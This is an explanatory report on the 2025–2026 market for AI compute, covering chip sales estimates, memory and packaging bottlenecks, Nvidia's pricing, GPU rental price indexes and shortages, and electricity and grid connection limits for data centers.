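Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides that by the model's average price. It then converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents by multiplying it by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. They count delivered chips, including some not yet installed in a data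 center.

Some of the growth comes from better chips and some from buying more of them. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (confidence interval 36 to 66%), after adjusting for inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then grew about twofold a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By late 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300, the newest of these, bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on an H100.

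If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's quarterly figures roughly match this, with total purchases rising 56%, from $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion a year later. Faster growth in computing power would require either better chips or a steeper rise in spending. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

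Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. But Google pays its manufacturing partners for these chips, while most Nvidia customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's large profit. An outside buyer would therefore save less by switching than this difference implies.

The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. The 4.6-fold figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which used an index that includes memory and communication between chips. A count of operations leaves out both. They matter because agents rely most on memory, the component now in short supply. A software agent builds up a long record of instructions, files and test results, and the model has to take account of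 that record at every step, though it often writes only a few hundred tokens in reply, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Storing the results of earlier calculations avoids repeating them, but requires enough memory to hold the results and fast connections to move them. Newer machines have improved in both respects. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 rack links 72 GPUs so closely that they can share stored results.

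### Why high profits do not bring instant expansion

A new memory factory costs $15 to 20 billion, according to CSIS, and takes several years to start operating. If the shortage ends before the factory opens, its output pushes the price of memory down further.

Memory makers have been through several busts. In 2023, for example, sales of phones and computers slumped after the pandemic, and all three of the largest memory makers lost money on memory. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues that AI has made such busts less likely. Memory makers used to sell the same standard product to many customers and had trouble predicting demand, he told reporters in August 2026, but SK Hynix now designs memory with its customers from an early stage and so learns about their plans sooner (Hwang, 2026). Earlier information helps a factory owner plan, but it would not prevent a slump if AI companies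 overestimated their own future sales.

Customers can take on some of a manufacturer's risk by paying up front. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and to pay for its lithography machines. If the AI boom ended, those customers would bear part of the loss. This makes it easier for manufacturers to commit to building, although a factory would still take years to finish.

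Having few suppliers can also slow expansion. Suppose that two companies each sell 50 units of memory at $10, and one of them adds 5 units. If the price must fall by 10% for buyers to take 5% more, it drops to $9. The company that expanded now earns $495 from 55 units, down from $500 from 50, so it would be worse off even if the new factory were free. A newcomer would have no existing revenue to lose, but few companies enter because the technology is so hard to master.

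This example leaves out rivalry and growing demand, which both encourage suppliers to expand. A supplier that waits may lose customers to one that builds, and expanding sacrifices little profit when demand is rising fast enough to keep prices high. The memory makers' large investments in 2026 suggest that these incentives outweighed the reasons to hold back. Market concentration therefore better explains why suppliers hesitated before the shortage than why they can't end it now.

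Much of the money buyers pay for AI chips never reaches TSMC and the memory makers, which would have to build the factories. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, while the four American designers spent about $52 billion on components. Most of the difference goes to the designers, above all Nvidia, although they also have research and other costs, and the two totals don't cover exactly the same chips.

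### Does Nvidia ration its chips?

The seller of a scarce product can raise the price until demand falls to match supply, or it can charge less and decide how much each buyer gets. The evidence suggests that Nvidia does a good deal of this rationing, even though its prices are high. In August 2026 it forecast 70% growth, while its customers' plans implied a doubling, which shows that it expected to leave some demand unmet at the prices it planned to charge.

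A rough calculation shows how far the price may have been from balancing supply and demand. With last year's sales indexed to 100, customers wanted 200 and Nvidia could supply 170. If a 1% increase in price reduces the quantity demanded by 1%, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by about 18% to eliminate the excess demand. If buyers respond half as strongly, the increase would have to be about 38%.

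Those figures may be too high, because rationing gives customers a reason to exaggerate. A company that needs 85 chips and expects to get 85% of its order will ask for 100. Binding orders discourage this, but customers can inflate a forecast without committing to buy more chips.

Price data are less informative. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, even though packaging was scarce and the H100 was still Nvidia's main product. This is consistent with Nvidia rationing chips rather than raising prices. But Epoch AI uses one representative price per year, so its data can't show what individual customers paid or whether the price briefly rose.

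Nvidia might hold its prices down because higher prices would encourage its largest customers to develop their own chips, and would favor the richest buyers when Nvidia would rather have many. Holding prices down also lets Nvidia choose who gets chips first. It can supply customers whose data centers are ready, so that finished chips don't sit in storage, but it can also favor companies for reasons that have little to do with how well they would use the chips.

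Because Nvidia allocates its chips instead of raising prices to match demand, the price of a new chip is a poor guide to scarcity. GPU rental prices may reflect some of that scarcity instead. A low chip price probably has less effect on chip production, because TSMC and the memory makers respond to what Nvidia pays them and promises to buy. If Nvidia raised its prices by 30% but paid its suppliers the same, they would have no additional money for factories. Some customers would switch to chips from Google or Amazon, but those need the same memory and packaging. Suppliers learn more about future demand from Nvidia's advance payments, described earlier, than from its list prices.

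TSMC's pricing has been similar, although this may be changing. In October 2026 it was considering raising CoWoS prices by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Packaging makes up about 15% of component cost, so the increase would add only about 3% to the cost of making a chip. That is far too little to deter buyers, but TSMC would earn more from each package. Memory makers, by contrast, have let prices rise a great deal, so a memory shortage raises prices much sooner.

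### What chipmakers are building

SK Hynix has announced the largest plans. On June 29, 2026, it said it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three sites in South Korea over the coming decades, and that it had moved up the schedule for its Yongin complex by 12 years. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports the company's warning that even this would not meet projected demand. Its near-term commitments are much smaller, including $38.1 billion approved in August for factories at Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*). This money is probably part of the long-term plan, not an addition to it.

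SK Hynix's first cleanroom at Yongin is due by February 2027 (Han (2026), *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*), but the company must then install and test machines there before it can sell much memory from the site. In August it also began work on a plant in Indiana costing more than $4 billion, with volume production planned for the third quarter of 2029 (Reuters (2026), *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*). The Indiana plant will stack and package memory made on wafers from South Korea, so it will relieve a shortage of capacity for that final step but will not increase the supply of memory wafers.

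Kwak expects memory to remain scarce until the end of 2030. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, because it makes them more willing to sign long contracts. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the memory bottleneck was expected to last through 2027, and CSIS also cites forecasts of shortages until at least 2027. Samsung, Micron and Chinese memory makers are investing heavily too, and a long shortage would give them time to bring new factories into production.

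TSMC planned $56 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 30% more than the year before, according to EnkiAI's *AI Supply Chain Meltdown 2026*, which cites Barron's. That total covers processor factories as well as packaging, and the packaging plans are easier to compare with past growth. Epoch AI compiled the packaging figures through 2025 from industry estimates. Later figures come from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

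| Date | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× |

Chen's sources reported that TSMC was still choosing equipment suppliers in July, while machines were taking at least seven to nine months to arrive. Late orders could therefore push some of the capacity planned for 2027 into 2028.

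The planned growth in packaging capacity is large in absolute terms but slower than the recent growth in sales of computing power. At 2.5-fold growth a year, computing power would increase about sixfold in two years. Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, so computing power per packaged wafer needed to rise by only about 30% to match that rate. If capacity only doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, each wafer will need to provide about three times as much computing power to sustain the same growth.

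Better chips could supply some of that improvement, and other companies could supply more packaging. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, and outside packaging firms are expanding as TSMC's customers look for alternatives. If better chips and extra packaging don't add enough, sales of computing power will grow more slowly than 2.5-fold a year even if TSMC builds everything on schedule.

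## What do GPU rental prices show?

GPU rental prices are a better guide to scarcity than Nvidia's prices for new chips, because many rental companies let their prices move with demand. Rentals are usually priced by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, and by autumn 2026 some customers were paying more than $10 an hour for newer chips. Several prices fell that November, which started an argument about whether the shortage was ending.

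### How companies rent compute

Most of the money in the rental market goes through privately negotiated contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides the market by length of commitment. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year contracts, often taking 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A long contract gives the lab a say in the cluster's design and the owner a steady income to borrow against. Smaller labs and AI startups mostly sign for one to three years. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year prices react most to a shortage because large buyers who run out of compute also turn to these shorter contracts.

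Customers can rent GPUs on demand, without a commitment. The provider posts an hourly price and changes it only occasionally, so in a shortage on-demand GPUs often sell out before they get more expensive. Interruptible GPUs, also called spot or preemptible, usually cost less because the provider can take them back at short notice. Renters can sublet spare capacity, often through a broker, and owners of idle machines can list them on marketplaces such as Vast.ai.

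The price of renting a GPU depends heavily on the rental terms. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives list prices for one of Microsoft's eight-GPU H100 servers in the eastern United States. The server cost $12.29 per GPU-hour on demand, about $7.90 with a one-year reservation, about $5.40 with a three-year reservation, and $2.27 if Microsoft could interrupt the rental.

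Customers also paid much more for short negotiated contracts in late 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists prices that data center companies disclosed, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per year. The last column converts them to prices per GPU-hour using SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 chips to 50 megawatts.

| Commitment | Seller | Price per megawatt-year | Rough price per GPU-hour |
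|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years | IREN | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| Five years or more | IREN, Nscale | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

Contract length explains only part of this gap. The companies signed at different times, for different chips and with customers of different financial strength, and CoreWeave did not disclose how it counts a megawatt. The discount for committing to a longer contract can also disappear. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to reserve GPUs for later. By then SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so the lower posted price did little to help companies that needed them.

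### Why quotes for the same chip differ several-fold

In October 2026, on-demand list prices for an H100 ranged from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour. The cheapest was a slower version of the chip in Runpod's community cloud, and the most expensive was Microsoft's server. Amazon charged 25% more in Northern California than in Virginia. Customers also pay for fast connections between servers, technical support and reliability, and large customers may negotiate prices well below these.

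A price index has to account for differences in hardware and rental terms. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) introduced an index for China. To build it, the company fixed a standard server, set rules for electricity, bandwidth and tax, and then converted Nvidia and Huawei chips into a unit based on the H100.

The best-known American indexes measure different things. Every month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about prices for one-year H100 contracts and reports the range covering the middle half. It checks the answers against actual deals, including some it arranged. Its composite index, updated hourly, combines this survey with cloud and marketplace prices and gives hyperscalers the most weight.

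Silicon Data publishes a daily index based on listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces. At launch, the company said it had used 3.5 million prices (Silicon Data, 2025). The index tracks neoclouds and hyperscalers separately. In mid-2026, an H100 cost about $2.60 an hour from neoclouds and $7.40 from hyperscalers. A third company, Ornn, uses the prices of completed rentals.

Whether a shortage shows up in GPU rental prices can depend on which index is used. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price rose 38%, while its composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. One likely reason is that many posted prices stayed the same after the GPUs had sold out.

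Indexes can also differ in volatility. In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64. An unofficial guide to Silicon Data's index, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, suggests that Ornn's is noisier because it covers less of the market. That is possible, but an index of listings may also look stable because sellers rarely change their listings.

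Advertised prices also tend to be higher than the prices people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed neocloud rentals in mid-October, which stood at $2.74, with a sample of 36 advertised rates, whose median was $3.53. The two samples covered different providers and dates, which may explain some of the 29% gap.

### The shortages of 2023 and 2026

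SemiAnalysis' H100 figures go back to 2023. The table gives the composite and SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts, both from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

| Period | One-year contract (per hour) | Composite index (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
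| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The H100 was new and scarce in 2023, so Nvidia rapidly expanded production. As more chips arrived, neoclouds competed to fill their data centers. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell by over 40% between late 2023 and October 2025, and Amazon cut its on-demand price by 44% in June 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were also reaching customers and offered cheaper computing, so most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling.

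Demand for H100s held up in late 2025 and then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis attributes this to AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of models with downloadable weights. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later.

Supply problems made the shortage worse. Memory prices soared in January, and server manufacturers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data center operators then delayed or abandoned installations because they no longer expected to earn enough from them.

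By March, almost no GPUs were left to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), half of the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers were trying to rent interruptible B200s from Amazon for $14 an hour. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer.

The rise after that was uneven. In July, an investment strategist at BCA Research saw rents holding firm for new chips but falling for older ones, and considered this an early warning because small businesses tend to cut their budgets first (高 (2026), in *AI周期走到“加时赛”，值得关注的四个资本开支泡沫预警信号*). But CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its chips that month, and other providers followed. Between August and October, Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100 time in the United States rose 15%, Runpod's price for its faster H100s rose 21%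 and Nebius' on-demand price rose 17%.

In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) declared that "GPU supply has gone to zero." This was an exaggeration, since EconoTimes' index of completed rentals still recorded H100 deals in October, at $2.74 an hour. That price was within the range for one-year contracts in late 2023, although the chip was now four years old. Newer chips were much more expensive. Ornn's B300 price peaked at around $14 an hour in mid-October.

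### Price cuts in late 2026

The first widely reported price cuts came from SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models and rents out computing power to other companies. SemiAnalysis told its clients in late November that SpaceX was charging $10 to $12 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs, down from about $15. The new price was roughly what SpaceX's largest customers paid, so most of the premium for small customers had disappeared. The news agency Cailianshe covered the report in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted.

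SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its contract for a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering the cluster to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% less than Ornn's H200 price at the time. Ornn's prices had been falling too. By late November, the H200 was down 16% from its peak earlier that month, the B200 was down 9%, and the B300 was down 24% from mid-October.

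Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that it needs less compute, because the H200 is an older chip and Anthropic may prefer newer ones. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the agreed capacity, though either side would soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Anthropic had told him it would very probably continue and wanted to rent much more, but an Anthropic executive had told analysts that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Either statement could be a negotiating position.

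Some startups had also rented more compute than they could use. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes further reporting by the same outlet, in which brokers said AI companies were reselling capacity that stood idle between training runs. One seller was a well-known startup that earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Prices on some long leases had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks. Brokers see a lot of resale because it is their business, and their accounts don't show how much of the market was affected.

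SemiAnalysis' broader survey found a smaller decline. Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply. An Nvidia-backed program was bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer capacity for shorter terms. Another 300 megawatts had to be leased to new tenants because American export rules had affected its overseas customers.

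The Nvidia program and the displaced capacity together came to about 0.9 gigawatts, or 3% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that AI data centers had at the end of 2025. This small addition could still move prices because very little capacity was open to new customers. For most of 2026, buyers had reserved nearly all new chips under contracts of up to five years.

Musk's explanation was that the market had split, with prices falling for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some larger clusters with fast internal networks (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get Cheaper* (2026)). Such a split is plausible because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many inference jobs can run on a few servers. But Musk has an obvious interest in making SpaceX's large clusters seem valuable. SemiAnalysis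 also found that customers could negotiate over orders of 20,000 GB300s, well above his 5,000-GPU threshold, for delivery from February 2027.

Differences in delivery dates may explain some of the disagreement. Musk was trying to rent GB300s for Grok's inference so that SpaceX could use its Colossus 2 data center entirely for training. He would consider only chips already running. So large clusters could still be scarce in December even if customers could bargain over those arriving in February.

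The shortage had eased, but prices were still high after these cuts. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that building a site and filling it with chips costs $43 to $57 million per megawatt. Spread over five years, that is about $2.00 to $2.70 per GPU-hour, before electricity, staff and interest. In late November, Ornn's B300 price was $10.87 per GPU-hour.

### What prices can prove about supply

Price and quantity both rose in 2026, so demand must have increased. A change in supply alone, such as the reduction caused by the abandoned server installations, would have moved them in opposite directions. In November, by contrast, supply appears to have grown faster than demand. Demand may not have fallen, but confirming this would require data on how many GPUs customers were renting.

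We can't infer the elasticity of supply from this. A simple estimate would divide the growth in supply by the 38% rise in the one-year H100 price over the same five months. Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, which implies an increase of about 46% over five months. The elasticity would then be 46 ÷ 38 = 1.2, which would make supply look quite responsive.

Most of this growth would have happened anyway, because companies had ordered many of the chips and started on the data centers before rents rose. Elasticity measures only the extra supply that the higher price caused. If supply would have grown 42% without the price rise, the extra supply was about 3% and the elasticity was 0.07. If it would have grown 30%, the extra supply was 12% and the elasticity was 0.32. We can't tell from rental prices which estimate is closer to the truth.

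Earlier years show that the simple calculation can be misleading. One-year H100 rental prices fell by about 39% between early 2024 and October 2025, yet sales of computing power grew at roughly the same 2.5-fold annual pace. Supply grew because of better chips and earlier investment, but the same method would give a negative elasticity, as though lower prices had caused companies to build more.

The H100 is also the wrong chip for this purpose because Nvidia has moved on to newer models, so higher H100 rental prices will hardly increase the number of H100s. Higher prices can keep old chips in service longer and may encourage companies to order newer ones, but neither effect shows up in a count of H100s.

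Short-term rents also exaggerate the incentive to build, which depends on what a data center will earn over several years. Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million per megawatt-year under a five-year contract. That is about a quarter of what CoreWeave reported for contracts of a few months, and close to the cost of construction and chips. If short-term rents double for six months, the price of long-term contracts may rise much less. Compute futures could eventually give builders a public price for compute at later dates.

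A better estimate would need records of when companies ordered chips, servers and sites, not just when the equipment arrived. It would also need a rise in demand unrelated to the cost of supply, such as one caused by the release of an unexpectedly popular model. Researchers could then compare orders with the plans companies had made before the release and track the difference for several years. SK Hynix's decision to bring forward its Yongin complex is evidence of this kind, because it changed an existing plan. But the company was responding to the memory market and its own forecasts, so GPU rents alone can't explain the decision.

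The 300 megawatts affected by export rules came onto the market for reasons unrelated to demand, so the resulting fall in price could help show how strongly customers respond to cheaper compute. But other new supply arrived at about the same time, and public data can't separate the effects.

### Who loses access when rents rise

The first customers to lose out are those who can't commit early or pay in advance. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are for customers who pay 25% up front. At the March 2026 price, renting 64 H100s for a year cost about $1.3 million, including $330,000 at the start. A leading lab can easily afford that, but a startup between funding rounds may not be able to. Some of the largest neoclouds had also stopped renting out single servers, so a customer with a small job could not always reduce the upfront payment by renting less.

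Large buyers competed for the smaller contracts too. AI labs renewed contracts for their old H100 and H200 clusters while waiting for new ones, which kept the older chips off the market. For much of 2026, newer AI labs struggled to get the best chips because hyperscalers and established labs could borrow more easily and sign five-year contracts. The new supply that SemiAnalysis described in December should help the newer labs most, since much of it is available on one- to three-year contracts.

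Universities are in a weaker position than startups, which can ask investors for more money if their sales are growing. A research group with a fixed $100,000 grant could rent about 59,000 H100-hours at the October 2025 price but only 43,000 at the March 2026 price, a drop of 28%. The group can't raise its own prices to cover the difference, and a grant paid in yearly installments is a poor match for a large prepayment or a three-year contract.

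These losses don't show up in the indexes, which record what customers pay or sellers ask, not the projects people gave up. Higher prices may direct compute to more valuable uses, as when a company with paying customers outbids one that would have left its GPUs idle. But they also favor whoever has more money. Academic research can benefit many people who never pay for it, so a low bid from a university doesn't mean its project is worth little.

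### Is idle capacity a sign of poor allocation?

Some idle capacity is useful. A lab needs spare machines in case others fail, and an inference provider needs enough machines for its busiest hours, which leaves some idle the rest of the time. Training clusters also have gaps between runs while researchers study the results and prepare the next experiment. Filling every gap would make urgent work wait.

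Resale can make use of the longer gaps. Suppose a startup rents 1,000 GPUs at $4 an hour each and leaves them idle one week in four. It effectively pays $5.33 for each GPU-hour it uses. If it can resell the idle week at $2 an hour, that falls to $4.67, and another company gets a week on 1,000 GPUs without anyone building more. Selling at half price is worthwhile because the startup has to pay for that week anyway.

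Selling idle GPU time works only if someone else can use the chips at that time. Moving data and software to a new cluster takes effort, and a buyer with sensitive information may not trust another startup's security. A company that serves customers every day can't rely on a cluster that is available one week in four. If these obstacles cost more than the idle time is worth, leaving the GPUs unused is reasonable.

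The growth of resale in late 2026 is ambiguous evidence of poor allocation. Renters were also subletting parts of their clusters during the severe shortage early that year, when spare capacity was easy to sell. Falling prices suggest that some of the later sellers had rented too much. The clearest sign of poor allocation would be GPUs that stayed idle for weeks while other companies were willing to pay more than it would cost to transfer them. Rental prices and brokers' accounts can't show how often that happens, because that requires data on how heavily each company uses its chips, which few companies publish.

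## Is there enough electricity for AI data centers?

Chips can sit idle because no data center has the power to run them, as Microsoft found in the autumn of 2025. The world generates far more electricity than AI uses, and American grids have spare capacity for most of the year. The harder problem for developers is getting a grid connection that will deliver hundreds of megawatts to a single site, even during the few hours when demand peaks. In the United States, getting one can take several years.

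### How much electricity AI uses

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That total covers data centers of every kind, including those that host websites and store files. Data centers focused on AI used only part of it, but their consumption grew by 50%. All data centers together used about 1.7% of the world's electricity, which totaled 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

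In November 2026, the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that all data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on governments' stated plans (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours, with AI-focused data centers tripling their electricity use between 2025 and 2030.

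AI data centers had an estimated 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. They would use 263 terawatt-hours if they ran at full power for a year. They used less than that in 2025 because some of the capacity opened late in the year and data centers rarely run at full power.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by all data centers | 485 TWh | About 1,000 TWh |
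| Energy used by AI-focused data centers | Up 50% on 2024 | About three times 2025 |
| Capacity of AI data centers | About 30 GW | Over 100 GW "plausible" |
| Power for the largest training run | Over 0.1 GW | 4–16 GW |

The last two projections come from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI.

Individual sites are growing faster than the total. The largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2, whose computing equipment could draw an estimated 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 4 GW in mid-2028. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, should eventually draw 1.2 GW, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

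Developers have announced far more than this. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, all the planned data centers together would need more power than the market's current peak demand, according to a summary of the IEA's outlook in 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Developers will not build all of these planned data centers.

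Forecasts of data center construction differ widely. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, forecasts that American builders will add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. At full power, 84 GW would use 736 terawatt-hours a year, which is more than the IEA's projected increase in data center electricity use for the entire world over five years. The IEA's figure is lower partly because it judges that shortages of equipment and chips have made fast growth less likely. SemiAnalysis sees the same shortages on the grid, but expects developers to get around them by generating power on site.

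### Generating power and delivering it

Two of the most detailed accounts of American grids differ on whether the country has enough power plants for its data centers. Works in Progress argues that there is enough electricity and that the difficulty is getting it to the data centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the country has trouble delivering electricity and is also short of power plants.

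Much of the disagreement is about whether to count spare electricity only at peak demand or throughout the year. Grid operators build for the peak, which lasts only a few hours a year, so a lot of equipment is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A new data center could run on existing plants for most of the year, but operators won't connect it on ordinary terms unless they can also supply it at the peak.

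SemiAnalysis measures the power available at the peak as headroom:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

Accredited supply is the output planners expect to be able to count on when the grid is under stress. Planners credit a gas plant with most of its capacity, minus a deduction for breakdowns. Solar panels get much less credit because in many places the grid is now most stretched around sunset. In some congested parts of Texas, new solar farms get almost none. Batteries help at sunset, but each additional four-hour battery adds less than the one before, because the remaining risk comes from shortages longer than four hours.

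Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American companies to add over 20 GW of solar and over 20 GW of batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. After the accreditation discount, they count barely 15 GW of new supply a year from all sources, and factories and households need some of it. They expect American headroom to turn negative by 2027. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has already secured less accredited supply than it needs to meet its reserve target for the year starting in mid-2027, with about 134.5 GW and a shortfall of 6.5 GW.

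Negative headroom means that the grid has a smaller reserve than its planners consider safe. This doesn't cause blackouts every evening, but adding a large new customer would make outages more likely during a heat wave or cold spell. If data centers could cut their demand during those hours, the same power plants could supply many more of them.

Rules and engineering practice both make it harder for data centers to use power flexibly. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, planners size upgrades as if every user were drawing power at once, and no framework rewards large users for cutting back when power is scarce. But some AI companies already tolerate interruptions. Meta aims to keep many of its own AI data centers running only 99% of the time, and these have no backup generators. The other 1% is about 88 hours a year, which could cover many peaks in demand, though equipment failures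 will use up some of that time. Batteries can also help. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030, because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half within a second.

More flexible rules would help outside America as well. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide and estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect in the near term. These totals include wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so they are a poor guide to how many data centers could connect.

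Even when a region has spare generation, its power lines may not be able to carry the electricity to where people need it. Operators then have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. Works in Progress puts the cost of congestion and similar inefficiencies on American grids at $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. High prices are slow to bring new lines, because a data center company can't simply order one, even if it is willing to pay ten times the usual rate. Private developers decide whether to build most American power plants, but grid operators usually plan the lines, and regulators decide how much of the cost customers will pay.

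### How a project gets connected

Works in Progress describes the process for connecting a power plant, which is much the same on every major American grid. Large users such as data centers go through a separate but similar process.

1. The developer files a request and joins a queue.
2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project included, finds the lines and transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
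3. The operator works out how to attach the project physically and gives the developer another quote.
4. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

For power plants with agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. The utility then had to build the upgrades, which helps explain why the whole process took a median of 55 months that year.

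Withdrawals delay the projects that remain. Each simulation includes the upgrades that earlier projects have agreed to pay for, so if one of those projects drops out, the operator may have to repeat the later studies. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had started operating. Operators now study many projects together, which makes each withdrawal less disruptive.

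Texas saves time by letting power plants connect before the utility has finished grid upgrades, as long as they switch off when the lines are full. Other grids offer a similar option, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower, guaranteed connection, which a plant needs to earn payments for being available at peak demand.

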